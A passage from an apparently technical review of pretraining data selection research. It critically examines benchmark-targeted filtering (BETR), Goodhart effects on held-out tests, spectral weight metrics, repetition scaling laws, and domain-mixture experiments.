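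The model trained on data chosen to resemble HellaSwag scored 28.7 on MMLU, and the unfiltered model scored 27.4. Guessing gives 25, so neither model had learned to do the test at this scale, and the low score does not show that narrow data destroyed knowledge. TriviaQA is better evidence of harm, because targeting HellaSwag cut the score there from 33.7 to 15.6. Targeting MMLU also lowered the HellaSwag score from 56.1 to 50.8.

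Five of the ten single-target models had a lower average than the unfiltered one. Targeting all ten benchmarks gave by far the best average, although that model scored lower on each benchmark than the model that targeted only that benchmark. The ten single-target models would average 65.0 if each were tested only on its own benchmark, which is 2.7 points higher than the model that targeted all ten.

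### Goodhart's law

Breadth across ten benchmarks did not amount to breadth in general. The team tested its longer runs on the 39 other benchmarks, and the ranking changed:

| Training data | RefinedWeb: ten targets | RefinedWeb: 39 others | Nemotron-CC: ten targets | Nemotron-CC: 39 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| Nemotron-CC HQ | – | – | 65.7 | 47.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
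| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Developers use the average score on the ten standard benchmarks as a measure of general ability. Among the datasets that weren't aimed at the ten, a higher average goes with a higher score on the other 39 benchmarks. The model that BETR aimed at the ten averaged 66.5 on them. If the pattern on DCLM-RefinedWeb had continued, it would have scored about 48 on the other 39, but it scored 44.2, the same as with no filtering.

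This also shows that a compute multiplier depends on the tests as well as the dataset. The data with a multiplier of 4.7 on the ten benchmarks gave no improvement on the 39. The gains on the ten were real, since the models correctly answered more questions they hadn't seen, but they didn't predict improvement on other tests.

On DCLM-RefinedWeb, the model trained on documents chosen to resemble the ten benchmarks did slightly better than the unfiltered model on most kinds of held-out task. It did worse on arithmetic and logic problems (20.8 against 22.5), which are not the main subject of any of the ten. On Nemotron-CC, it beat the unfiltered model by 3.5 points overall and trailed only the models trained on broader selections.

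Two features of the comparison make the reversal look a little clearer than it is. The version of BETR aimed at the 39 benchmarks was not evaluated on held-out benchmarks, and it used their questions without separating training from test sets. DCLM-Baseline is a fairer comparison, but it may have had an advantage, because the 39 benchmarks come from the DCLM project's own test suite and the project's developers chose their filter by testing candidates against benchmarks.

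### Aiming at many varied benchmarks

The ten standard benchmarks are the held-out test for the version aimed at the 39. Its average score on them matched or slightly beat DCLM-Baseline's (65.0 against 64.8 on DCLM-RefinedWeb, and 66.6 against 65.9 on Nemotron-CC). But on PIQA and HellaSwag, it needed more computation than no filtering did to reach the same scores (compute multipliers of 0.5 and 0.7).

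The team then varied the number of targets, adding the 39 benchmarks in two random orders. The average on the ten stayed flat from one target to five, then rose steadily up to 39, in both orders and on both pools. This is some of the best evidence in the study for diversity, but covering the right kinds of task may matter more than variety, since a longer list is more likely to include something similar to the held-out tests. The 39 include Jeopardy, which is much like TriviaQA, and OpenBookQA, another set of science questions.

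Benchmarks were mostly better targets for BETR than sources of text were. Targeting the 39 benchmarks gave an average of 60.9 on the ten tests, compared with 55.9 for Wikipedia, 52.3 for code from GitHub, and 56.0 with no filtering. Targeting a collection of school mathematics problems gave 60.4, although none of the ten tests is mainly about mathematics.

### Why the selected text helps

Leaked test questions are the most obvious alternative explanation. Mizrahi and colleagues checked for them by removing passages from DCLM-RefinedWeb that shared runs of 8 to 13 words with the ten benchmarks, and the average fell only from 62.5 to 62.3. This check misses paraphrases, and they didn't apply it to Nemotron-CC because so much of that pool is rephrased text. Choosing documents to resemble the test questions instead of the training questions gave an average of 62.4, so using the exact test questions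 gave almost no benefit. The method still counts as training on the test task under the definition that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use.

BETR and its rivals also selected different documents. The selections made by DCLM-Baseline and by the version of BETR aimed at the 39 benchmarks overlapped by only 32%, yet the resulting models scored almost the same on both groups of benchmarks. The two versions of BETR overlapped more, by 47%, but produced models with different strengths. The number of documents two datasets share is therefore a poor predictor of whether models will learn the same things from them.

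One possible reason is that filters help largely by what they throw away. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied filters that learn to tell a small, trusted reference set from ordinary web text. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a document *x* the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of the document in the reference set and in the web text. A document scores highly if it is much more likely in the reference set than on the web, so the filter avoids text typical of the web as well as seeking text typical of the reference set. In their experiments with 350-million-parameter models, stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy. But for most reference sets, very strict filtering made the models worse at predicting the reference set itself.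 The exception was when ARC-Easy was also the reference set, in which case both improved.

BETR's last step is a similar classifier, so it probably removes some junk whatever its target. That would help explain the good result from mathematics problems, and why selections with little overlap can perform alike. Junk removal can't explain the single-target results, where the choice of benchmark clearly determined which abilities improved.

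Vocabulary may also play a part. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how closely a corpus matches a benchmark from word frequencies alone:

$$\mathrm{UCE} = -\sum_{w} Q(w) \log P(w)$$

Here Q(w) is the frequency of word *w* in the benchmark and P(w) its frequency in the corpus, and a lower value means a closer match. They trained models with 3.36 billion parameters on three corpora, and on all eight benchmarks in that comparison, the corpora ranked in the same order by this measure as by the models' accuracy. Pretrained models usually answer multiple-choice questions by picking the option they give the highest probability, so familiarity with the wording should help.

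Kim and colleagues then built a filter that keeps the 20% of documents that most improve the match with seven target benchmarks. For 1.34-billion-parameter models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, filtering raised the average score on the targets from 59.1 to 61.9. The average on four other tests rose from 42.6 to 43.4, which is within the variation between training runs. On DCLM text, filtering raised the target average by 4.1 points, or 3.4 after they removed documents that overlapped with the tests, so contamination may account for some of the gain.

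Word matching did not predict which corpora were better for grammar, arithmetic or tests in other languages. BETR doesn't seem to work by matching words either, since the text it selected matched the targets' word frequencies less closely than the text selected by the word filter.

### Replications and rival methods

Both independent tests of BETR from 2026 confirm that it raises scores on its target benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues used their seven benchmarks as targets, BETR raised the average score on those seven and lowered the average on the four others, the same trade-off the Apple team had found. Kim and colleagues' word-frequency filter scored higher than BETR on the targets in three of four settings.

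The other test is in *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), which proposes a rival method. It runs each document through an existing language model and records which neurons respond most strongly in each layer, about 0.3% of them. It then picks the documents that activate the same neurons as the target questions do. The experiments used models with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens out of a pool of 150 billion, and six benchmarks:

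| Selection method | Average, one model per target | Average, one model for all six |
|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 44.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational quality) | – | 47.4 |
| BETR | 48.8 | 44.4 |
| Neuron matching | 49.8 | 48.5 |

Targeting ten benchmarks together worked well in the Apple study, but BETR scored only 44.4 here with all six targets, possibly because the targets were combined differently. In the Apple study, all the questions competed in one ranking. Here, the researchers made a separate selection for each target, with a sixth of the budget each, and merged the selections without removing duplicates. They describe the result as a lower bound. Neuron matching lost only 1.3 points under the same procedure, so BETR seems to be more sensitive to how targets are combined.

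Other projects have adopted parts of the method. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) uses a version with a sample of about one million documents, and scores each document by its highest similarity to any benchmark question instead of its best rank. Raw similarity may favour benchmarks whose questions read like ordinary web pages, whereas ranking gives every question its own closest documents. *OPUS* (2026) uses the same kind of similarity score to build a small set of benchmark-like documents, totalling 30 million tokens. It selects data continually during training, favouring text that moves the model in the direction that training on this set would.

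*Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered-Importance Sampling*, also from Apple, sorts general text into clusters and samples each cluster according to how often it occurs in a small target dataset. Nait Saada and colleagues found that this method imitates a reference set better than a classifier does. It also gave higher benchmark scores than the classifier when the reference set was the benchmark itself, but lower scores when the reference set was a general collection of instructions.

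In the Apple study, Mizrahi and colleagues used only English text, left out code, and stopped before fine-tuning. They cite earlier work suggesting that gains from better pretraining data usually persist through later training, but they didn't test this for BETR. Kim and colleagues also leave open whether the effect of vocabulary lasts through fine-tuning. Later training might restore much of what a narrow selection leaves out.

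### How the best filtering rate changes with scale

Keeping the top 10% of tokens was a convenient standard, not necessarily the best choice. The Apple team therefore trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC, ranked by similarity to the ten benchmarks. Strict filtering was best for small training budgets and lighter filtering for large ones. They summarised the trend as

$$F = 0.00004 \times C^{0.25}$$

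where F is the best percentage of tokens to keep and C is the number of operations in training. For 10^20 operations, C^0.25 is 100,000, so F is 4%. On DCLM-RefinedWeb the trend was weaker, with F = 0.006 × C^0.14.

| Operations | Formula for Nemotron-CC | Best of the tested rates on Nemotron-CC | Formula for DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| 10^22 | 13% | 10% | 7% |
| 10^23 | 22% | 30% | 10% |

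The formula gives 22% at 10^23 operations, and the study's headline figure of 30% is the closest of the four rates it tested. The headline figure is also an extrapolation, because the largest models behind these curves used about 6 × 10^21 operations. The Nemotron-CC formula passes 100% at about 4 × 10^25 operations, so it must stop being accurate before that point.

A larger budget usually means both a larger model and more training tokens. To separate their effects, the team kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and varied only the tokens, and found that the best percentage rose with the number of tokens to the power 0.13. If model size and tokens have independent power-law effects and grow at the same rate, the exponent for model size is about 0.37. Doubling the model size would then multiply the best percentage by about 1.29, and doubling the tokens would multiply it by about 1.09.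 This is a rough inference, but it agrees with the theory that larger models have more room for the rarer skills and facts in broad data.

The best filtering rate must also depend on how good the ranking is. In the neuron-matching experiments, with HellaSwag as the target, keeping less than 20% of the pool lowered BETR's score by 0.5 points, while neuron matching improved from 60.5 to 62.3 when it kept 5%. The models used about 2 × 10^20 operations, for which the DCLM-RefinedWeb formula gives a best rate of about 4%, so BETR should have improved too. It may not have because the pool was small; 5% of it is 7.5 billion tokens, a quarter of the training budget.

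That problem also affects large training runs. The Apple analysis of filtering rates assumes unlimited data, but the top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens, and developers often train on more than 15 trillion. With strict filtering, they would have to repeat text, which makes lighter filtering more attractive.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the extreme case of limited data and unlimited computation. They took 670 million tokens of raw web text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, applied five standard filters, and trained models of different sizes for as long as was useful. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text than with any of the five filters. Large enough models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in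 random order, presumably because knowing which words occur together still provides some information.

The results contradict the Apple study less than they seem to. The Apple team's "unfiltered" text had already been through a cleaning process like one of the five filters, which kept 13% of the raw tokens. Mohri and colleagues also tested no filter aimed at particular tasks, and they mainly measured average loss on three collections of text, not benchmark scores. Their results are therefore more about general cleaning than about the choice of a target.

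The crossover also requires more computation as the pool of text grows. With a one-billion-parameter model, raw text overtook the cleaned version after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, but only after about ten passes through a pool of 10 billion. For all 240 trillion tokens in their copy of Common Crawl, they project that raw text would overtake filtered text at around 10^30 operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far. Until then, they expect filtering to remain important when computation is the limiting factor.

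## Removing diversity from half of training and then restoring it

Each model in the BETR experiments trained on a single selection of text from start to finish. Developers often change the data partway through, so it also matters whether a model can recover from a poor early phase once it gets diverse data. Zou and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment and concluded that a model recovers from heavy repetition but not fully from a loss of variety. Their evidence, which comes from the models' weights rather than from task scores, is weaker than this conclusion suggests.

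### Four training runs

The team trained four language models from scratch. Each had about 0.6 billion parameters in 32 layers and processed about 1.2 trillion tokens over roughly 72,000 updates, or steps.

| Run | First half of training | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Diverse data without duplicates | Diverse data |
| High learning rate | Same as the baseline | Same as the baseline |
| Repeated | A random 10% of the baseline's samples, ten times each | Same as the baseline |
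| Rewritten | The baseline's samples, reworded by another model | Same as the baseline |

In three of the runs, the learning rate gradually fell to a tenth of its peak. In the high-learning-rate run, the control for training settings, it stayed high throughout.

For the rewritten run, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters classified each sample as text, exercise or code. It rewrote text in very simple words and sentences, translated code into JavaScript, and copied exercises unchanged.

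Zou and colleagues treat repetition and rewriting as simplified versions of two features of real benchmark-driven data, which shows the model the same patterns repeatedly and leaves out unusual forms. But neither altered dataset is very narrow. A random tenth of the samples has roughly the same topics as the whole, in the same proportions, and still amounts to about 60 billion tokens. The rewriting keeps most of the content and leaves the exercises unchanged, though they are probably the part most like a benchmark. The experiment is therefore better evidence about repetition and variety of style than about the kind of topic selection that BETR performs.

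### Three measurements of the weights

A weight matrix W is a grid of numbers that a layer uses to turn one list of numbers into another. It stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, called its singular values. The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of WᵀW. At the start of training, the weights are random and the eigenvalues fall within a limited range. Training makes the weights correlated, and some eigenvalues become far larger than the rest.

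The spectral exponent, α, describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, explain the usual method, which is to fit a power law to the upper part of the distribution:

$$p(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}, \qquad \lambda_{\min} < \lambda < \lambda_{\max}$$

Eigenvalues around 100 have a hundredth of the density of eigenvalues around 10 if α is 2, and a millionth if α is 6. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues.

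According to the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization, a heavy tail is a sign that a layer has learned a lot of structure from its data. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports exponents for nearly 10,000 matrices from more than 50 released networks. Of these exponents, 70% to 80% were between 2 and 4, and another 10% to 20% were below 2. Practitioners now often treat the range from 2 to 6 as healthy, with higher values suggesting too little training and lower ones suggesting overfitting. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes using this range to monitor checkpoints while fine-tuning a Polish language model. Zou and colleagues summarize a model mainly by the share of its matrices with exponents in this range.

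Effective rank measures how many directions a matrix makes real use of. A common definition is

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

where the σ are the singular values. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2.2, because one direction dominates. Zou and colleagues associate a higher effective rank with information that is spread more widely through the network, and a sharp drop with collapse. They mostly track how it changes between checkpoints.

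Change variance measures how unevenly updates are spread across layers, and the team uses it to tell broad adaptation from changes concentrated in a few places. In the feed-forward matrices they plotted, it was high in early and late layers and low in the middle. The repeated and rewritten runs had nearly the same profile as the baseline, while the high learning rate made the variance about 1.3 times larger. The team concluded that change variance mainly reflects the training settings, whereas effective rank and the layer-by-layer exponents reflect the data.

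### The size of the lasting gap

The paper gives the percentage of matrices with exponents from 2 to 6. Every percentage matches a whole number out of 224, the total that seven matrices in each of 32 layers would give. The counts below are inferred from the percentages using that total. Diverse data returned at about step 36,000.

| Run | Step 2,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 72,000 | Final share |
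|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 136 | 183 | 177 | 178 | 176 | 78.6% |
| High learning rate | 139 | 129 | 129 | 137 | 137 | 61.2% |
| Repeated | 132 | 179 | 183 | 180 | 182 | 81.3% |
| Rewritten | 137 | 173 | 175 | 174 | 173 | 77.2% |

Zou and colleagues describe the repeated run as recovering and the rewritten run as having a persistent gap. They infer that early data matters disproportionately and that correcting it later is inefficient.

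The persistent gap is only three matrices out of 224, which is weak evidence of lasting damage. The repeated run finished six matrices above the baseline, and nobody takes that larger difference as evidence that repetition has a lasting benefit. Changing the learning rate made a difference of 39 matrices.

The gap shrank from ten matrices to three after diverse data returned, because the baseline's count fell. The baseline had 183 matrices in the range at step 20,000 and 176 at the end, with no change in the kind of data it was getting, while the rewritten run had 173 at both points. If a higher count means a better model, the baseline got worse during most of its training, which is hard to believe.

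The paper mentions no repeated runs with different random seeds, so we can't directly estimate chance variation. If each matrix independently had a 78.6% chance of being in the range, the count would have a standard deviation of roughly six. Matrices in one network aren't independent, so the true standard deviation could be higher or lower. The rewritten run was below the baseline at all three later checkpoints, but these checkpoints come from the same two runs, so they don't show how much results would vary across new runs. A small change in an exponent can also alter the count, since a matrix drops out when its exponent moves from 5.9 to 6.1.

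The layer-by-layer results add some support to the conclusion. The clearest differences were in the attention value projections, the matrices that determine what information one token passes to another. Zou and colleagues report that these largely returned to the baseline pattern in the repeated run, while the exponents stayed high in the upper layers in the rewritten run. But their descriptions are inconsistent. In the caption to the final exponents, they attribute persistent deviations in deeper layers to both runs. In another caption, they note that the repeated run still had pronounced swings in effective rank at the end, even though its overall count had recovered.

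The learning rate also complicates the comparison between early and late data. It followed a falling cosine curve, so it averaged about three times as high in the first half of training as in the second. The altered data therefore produced larger updates than the diverse data meant to undo its effects. Training on the two halves in the opposite order, or with a constant learning rate, would help separate the effect of coming first from the effect of larger updates.

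The most important omission is task scores for the four models, which appear in neither the main text nor the appendix. The controlled experiment therefore can't support the abstract's claims that benchmark-aligned data improves narrow scores and that broader data generalises better. The paper also compares released vision-language models, but these differ in many other ways. The closest evidence on tasks is Velasco and Roque's experiment with plain English. Their models never returned to the original text during pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the largest ones scored almost the same as models trained on the original text.

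### Do spectral measures predict ability?

The experiment would still be informative if these measurements reliably predicted how well a model generalises. Yang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that such measurements can. They trained 360 transformers on translation with different settings and amounts of data, and also studied 51 released language models from eight families. Measures based on the shape of the eigenvalue distribution predicted test performance better than measures based on the size of the weights. But they warn that estimates of the exponent can be unstable, and they don't expect any measure that ignores the data to work for all models.

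Later results are less favourable to α. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) compares several spectral measures on image classifiers and calls α a poor predictor of quality. Michael Mahoney, one of the founders of the heavy-tail theory, was on the team. A smaller α is supposed to be better, so α and accuracy should have a negative Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was −0.70, 0.00 and 0.95 for older versions of three model families, and 0.58 for a larger set of newer models.

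Wilson and colleagues propose a different measure, calculated from the eigenvalues of the final layer. Lower values should mean a better model, and the measure's correlation with accuracy was −0.66 for the Pythia language models and −0.77 for Qwen3.5. Each group had only six models, so a correlation at least as strong as 0.77, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in ten. Even if this measure works, that doesn't validate counting exponents between 2 and 6.

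Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, came closer to the question of diversity by testing whether a model's weights predict how much its performance drops on data unlike its training data. They used 116 models, including models of text, images, speech and proteins, in 15 groups defined by architecture and training method. The table gives the average strength of the correlation, ignoring its direction.

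| Predictor | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One spectral measure, all models pooled | 0.245 |
| Average α, within groups | 0.448 |
| Number of parameters, within groups | 0.686 |
| A spectral measure chosen for each group | 0.824 |

Within a group, the number of parameters was a better guide to robustness than α. Choosing a different measure for each group gave the best result, but Bae and colleagues chose the measures using the same models they tested them on, and each group had only 5 to 16 models. In a stronger test, they recorded predictions for new families of models before evaluating them, and the predicted direction was correct for all three kinds of data (brain recordings, genomes and proteins). But the direction differed between groups, so a change that indicates robustness in one type of model can indicate fragility in another, which is a problem for any fixed healthy range.

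A higher effective rank isn't necessarily better, either. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that, up to a point, stronger weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, lowered the rank of attention matrices while performance improved, both in pretraining and after fine-tuning. Bae and colleagues propose that spreading a model's internal features over more weak directions makes it less robust to unfamiliar data, because more of those directions can be disturbed. They measure a different kind of rank from Zou and colleagues.

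The fitted exponent α also depends on things other than what a layer has learned. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, found that long, thin matrices tend to get higher exponents because of their shape, so a well-trained layer can look undertrained. This bias should largely cancel when the same matrix is compared across Zou and colleagues' four runs, but applying the same range of 2 to 6 to every matrix still holds a square attention matrix to a different standard than a feed-forward matrix four times as long as it is wide. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) also reports that moving the end points of the fit can change α while the concentration of the eigenvalues barely changes.

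Another possible explanation for the rewritten run is that its text was easier to predict, which could change the weights without any loss of ability. Rewriting text in common words probably makes it more predictable. *Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training* (2026) found that how easily nearby words predict the next token affects how the scale of the weights grows, at least for ordinary text, though the relationship did not hold for code.

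None of these studies compares models that differ only in the variety of their early data, so spectral measures might work better in that setting. Testing this would take fairly little work, because the four models already exist and only need to be scored on tasks.

### Removing duplicated prompts

Zou and colleagues do report task scores in a separate experiment on a vision-language model, which takes images and text. In its training data, the same instruction often appeared several times within one sample, for example in the system message, the user's message and the caption. The duplication rate was about 75%. The team kept only one copy of each instruction and left the images, tasks and answers unchanged.

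| Group of tests | With duplicates | Duplicates removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, images and text | 56.9 | 58.9 | +2.0 |
| General, text only | 38.4 | 37.1 | −1.3 |
| Business, images and text | 35.0 | 37.6 | +2.7 |
| Business, text only | 48.0 | 58.8 | +10.8 |
| Following instructions | 54.2 | 56.2 | +2.1 |

Scores rose in four of the five groups. The largest gain came mostly from one test, keyword extraction, where the score rose from 17.9 to 59.0. The other three tests in that group improved by less than one point on average. The one decline came from a single test of graduate-level science questions, where the score fell by 5.2 points while scores on the other two tests in the group rose slightly. Removing duplicates generally helped, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on which tests are averaged.

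The share of matrices with exponents from 2 to 6 fell from 61.6% to 58.9%. If this model also has 224 matrices in total, as the percentages suggest, the count fell from 138 to 132. The spectral summary got slightly worse while most scores improved. Zou and colleagues call this difference mild and take it as a sign that overall summaries can miss changes in particular layers. That is reasonable, but a drop of six matrices is twice the three-matrix gap that they treat as evidence of lasting harm in the rewritten run.

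They also distinguish repetition that leaves the range of content intact from data construction that narrows it, and argue that narrowing does more damage. The prompt experiment is compatible with this view but doesn't test it, because the team didn't narrow the content and measure the scores for comparison.

### How much repetition costs

Earlier research had given good reason to expect the repeated run to do fairly well. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues proposed formulas for the value of repeated data, and Zou and colleagues cite their work as evidence that heavy repetition can do harm. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that about four passes through a dataset are nearly as good as the same amount of new text. Further passes gave meaningful gains up to about 16 and none after about 40. These results apply when all of the data repeats.

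Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied the more common case in which only one source is scarce. In more than 2,000 runs, they mixed a limited amount of target text, such as German or mathematical web pages, with unlimited general text. The number of passes through the target text is

$$r = \frac{h \, D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

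where h is the target's share of training, D_total is the total number of training tokens, and D_target is the number of distinct target tokens. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. These shares look very different, but the larger model trained for longer, and at 100 tokens per parameter both come to about 20 passes.

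Across the settings Sedova and colleagues tested, the best number of passes over the target text grew with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. More passes eventually raised the loss on new target text, because the model began to memorise. Larger models started to overfit sooner, but reached a lower loss before they did. Sedova and colleagues attribute the high tolerance for repetition to the general text, which keeps supplying new examples.

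Their formula for the value of the repeated text, which they take from the 2023 work, is

$$D_T = D_{\text{target}}\big(1 + r_1(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1})\big)$$

Here D_T is the equivalent amount of new target text, and r₁ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The first few passes are worth almost as much as new text. After very many passes, D_T levels off at 1 + r₁ times the amount of original target text. General tokens never repeat, so they keep their full value.

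This gives a rough idea of what to expect from Zou and colleagues' repeated run. If r₁ is 15, a round number chosen for illustration, ten passes through 60 billion tokens are worth about 466 billion new tokens instead of 600 billion. With the second half, the whole run is worth about 1.07 trillion tokens, or 89% of the baseline. That loss probably makes little difference to a model that trains on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. The good recovery is therefore unsurprising, and it is little evidence of what would happen if the early data left out whole topics.

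Sedova and colleagues also compared repetition with breadth. They ranked web documents by quality, trained on the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% mixed with unfiltered text, and measured the loss on the text used to define high quality. The top 5% did best up to about 5 billion training tokens, but then the top 10% overtook it. By 30 billion tokens, the top 10% had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%. The top 1% contained the best documents, but the model saw them too many times. This agrees with the Apple team's finding that lighter filtering is better for larger budgets.

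### Recovery measured by loss

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested recovery by measuring how well models predict text. They trained models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, using either English or one of four other kinds of data (code, mathematics, German or Finnish) for the first half of training. In the second half, every model got three updates on English for each update on the other kind. At all three sizes, the models that began with other data ended with a substantially higher loss on English. Harwani and Zheng call this primacy bias, which means that early data makes later data harder to learn.

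But the two groups also trained on very different amounts of English, which made up 87.5% of training for models that began with it and only 37.5% for the others. Harwani and Zheng consider each half long enough for the models to have largely converged, in which case the extra English should matter little. However, the largest model trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes of text in total, or 1.4 bytes per parameter, so more English would probably still have improved it.

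They also tried a remedy, which they call exposure therapy. Throughout training, they replaced 30% of the updates with updates on a fixed sample of the English text. This reduced the loss on English, and also the average loss on English and the other data combined. They interpret this as a better use of the model's capacity. The shares of data offer a simpler explanation:

| Billion-parameter model | English | Other data | Loss on English | Combined loss |
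|---|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 87.5% | 12.5% | Lowest | Generally highest |
| Other data first | 37.5% | 62.5% | Highest | Generally in between |
| Other data first, with exposure therapy | 56% | 44% | In between | Lowest |

The loss on English falls as the share of English rises. The combined loss, which weights both kinds of data equally, is lowest when the shares are closest to equal, as expected from diminishing returns. The order of the data may also matter, but to test this convincingly, every model would need to be trained on the same total amount of each kind.

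Harwani and Zheng's experiments with small image classifiers are better evidence of a lasting effect. The networks first trained on images with random labels, then trained four times as long on images with mostly correct labels, until their accuracy stopped improving. Narrow networks still ended up less accurate than networks of the same size that had correct labels from the start, while wide networks showed almost no difference. Random labels are much more harmful than simplified text, but the result makes it plausible that models with little spare capacity recover badly. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens may well have little spare capacity, so the conclusion about the rewritten run could be right even though the spectral counts don't establish it.

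A narrow early phase can also help. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) examined the effects of training a model on abstract, artificial data before, during or after ordinary language pretraining. Early exposure produced lasting gains, measured by fine-tuning the models on question-answering tasks. Adding more phases of abstract data later had mixed effects. Data that teaches a useful general procedure may therefore be a good start even if it contains very little of the variety of language.

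Early data can also leave traces that don't show in performance. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another. The early exposure left lasting structure inside the models even when they had no measurable skill in the first language, and that structure could support later learning. A lasting difference in a model's weights may therefore indicate harm or a hidden advantage, or it may not affect performance at all.

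## Changing the shares of domains and languages

Zou and colleagues couldn't determine from their experiment whether losing variety does lasting harm. Other researchers have varied the shares of whole domains or languages, evaluated the resulting models and, in one case, followed them through fine-tuning. Their results also test some of the theoretical predictions, including the one that performance changes little among moderate mixtures but drops steeply near the extremes.

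### Five kinds of logic problem

Xu and Zheng (2026), in *Everything in Moderation*, varied the mid-training mixture of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used the five domains of KOR-Bench, a benchmark whose problems state their own rules, so a model must apply them rather than recall facts. The domains are ciphers, arithmetic with newly defined operations, formal logic, constraint puzzles, and counterfactual reasoning from invented premises. The domains' rules don't depend on one another, which limits transfer between domains but doesn't rule it out.

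A program generated new training problems from the benchmark's rule definitions and solved them, so the data closely matches the benchmark's tasks but contains no test questions. Each run used about 1.5 billion tokens, including a fixed set of other reasoning problems. Only the five domains' shares of the remaining data varied between runs. Xu and Zheng trained models on 30 mixtures, with five random seeds for each. The table gives the average accuracy on each domain, grouped by that domain's own share.

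| Domain | Share under 10% | 10–40% | Over 40% | Mixtures over 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | 43.8 | 51.0 | 42.2 | 3 |
| Operations | 51.9 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 2 |
| Logic | 39.6 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 57.5 | 81.2 | 78.2 | 1 |
| Puzzles | 6.1 | 13.1 | 10.5 | 5 |

Every domain did best at a moderate share. The evidence that low shares do worse is much stronger than the evidence that high shares do, since some of the high-share averages come from a single mixture. As a check, Xu and Zheng trained 12 more mixtures and fitted a parabola to each domain's accuracy. All five parabolas peaked inside the tested range. When they shuffled the results at random among the mixtures, this happened only about 1% of the time.

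The results fit the prediction that accuracy changes little across moderate shares and falls sharply at extreme ones. In the 12 extra mixtures, every share was between 12% and 34%, and average accuracy over the five domains varied only from 54.4 to 57.2. A mixture with 60% logic averaged 41.0, and one with 72.3% ciphers averaged 36.6.

The decline at high shares is harder to reconcile with theory. Shukor and colleagues assume that if the training domains are disjoint and the target is one of them, its best share is close to 100%. But accuracy on operations was 77.2 at a share of 20% and only 43.5 at 60%, which is below the model's score of 60.4 before any mid-training.

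Competition for capacity can't explain this, because a domain should get more capacity as its share rises. Training on other domains could improve performance enough to make the best share less than 100%, but that doesn't easily explain such a large drop. Repetition may be involved, since a larger share means more problems built from the same 25 types of rule. Xu and Zheng acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of a domain's share from those of repetition and diversity. They also measured the accuracy of complete answers, whereas mixing laws predict loss, and a change in one may not match a change in the other.

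A smaller replication used the 4-billion-parameter version of the model and eight mixtures. Moderate shares were again best for all five domains, but the fitted peak for counterfactual problems moved from 26% to 8.5%. Accuracy on those problems barely depended on their share, so the location of the peak means little. Still, it would be risky to use the best shares from one model size at another.

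Models trained on nine of the mixtures were also tested outside KOR-Bench, and equal shares of the five domains did not always give the best score. On CounterBench, a test of counterfactual reasoning whose problems were not in the training data, equal shares gave the highest score, 79.5, compared with 69.9 for the mixture dominated by ciphers. On the multiple-choice version of ZebraLogic, a set of constraint puzzles, equal shares gave 38.2, while three other mixtures gave scores above 41.

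### Why five best shares do not make one best mixture

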